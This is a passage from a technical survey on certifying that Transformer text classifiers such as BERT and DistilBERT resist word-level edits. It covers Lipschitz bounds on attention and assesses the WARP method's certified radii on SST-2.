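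For a Transformer, the certificate also needs a usable Lipschitz bound on attention. If the margin is 4 and a synonym swap moves the embedding by 0.4, certifying that swap requires the logit gap to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The worst-case calculation for twelve attention layers gave $10^{47}$, and the Transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained with an enforced bound of 10 lost almost half its accuracy. Methods for images either redesign attention or compute local constants, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider these methods difficult to transfer to edit distance.

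*WARP* (2026) computes Lipschitz-based radii for BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. The method corrects wrong predictions by changing the weights of an inner layer, then certifies the corrected predictions. On SST-2, the mean radius was 0.222 for DistilBERT and 0.020 for BERT. The radii measure distance in a continuous space, not the number of edits. They are far larger than a worst-case bound for all of BERT's layers would allow, so they presumably cover only the part of the network after the repaired layer.

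In tests with random perturbations, the predicted label first changed at about 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. *WARP* concludes that the true robustness is much greater than the guarantee. Random perturbations are weak evidence for this, because an attack that searches for the worst direction might find a label change much closer to the certified radius. If the radius does apply to an inner layer, converting it into a number of edits would also require a bound on the tokenizer and all the layers before the repaired one.
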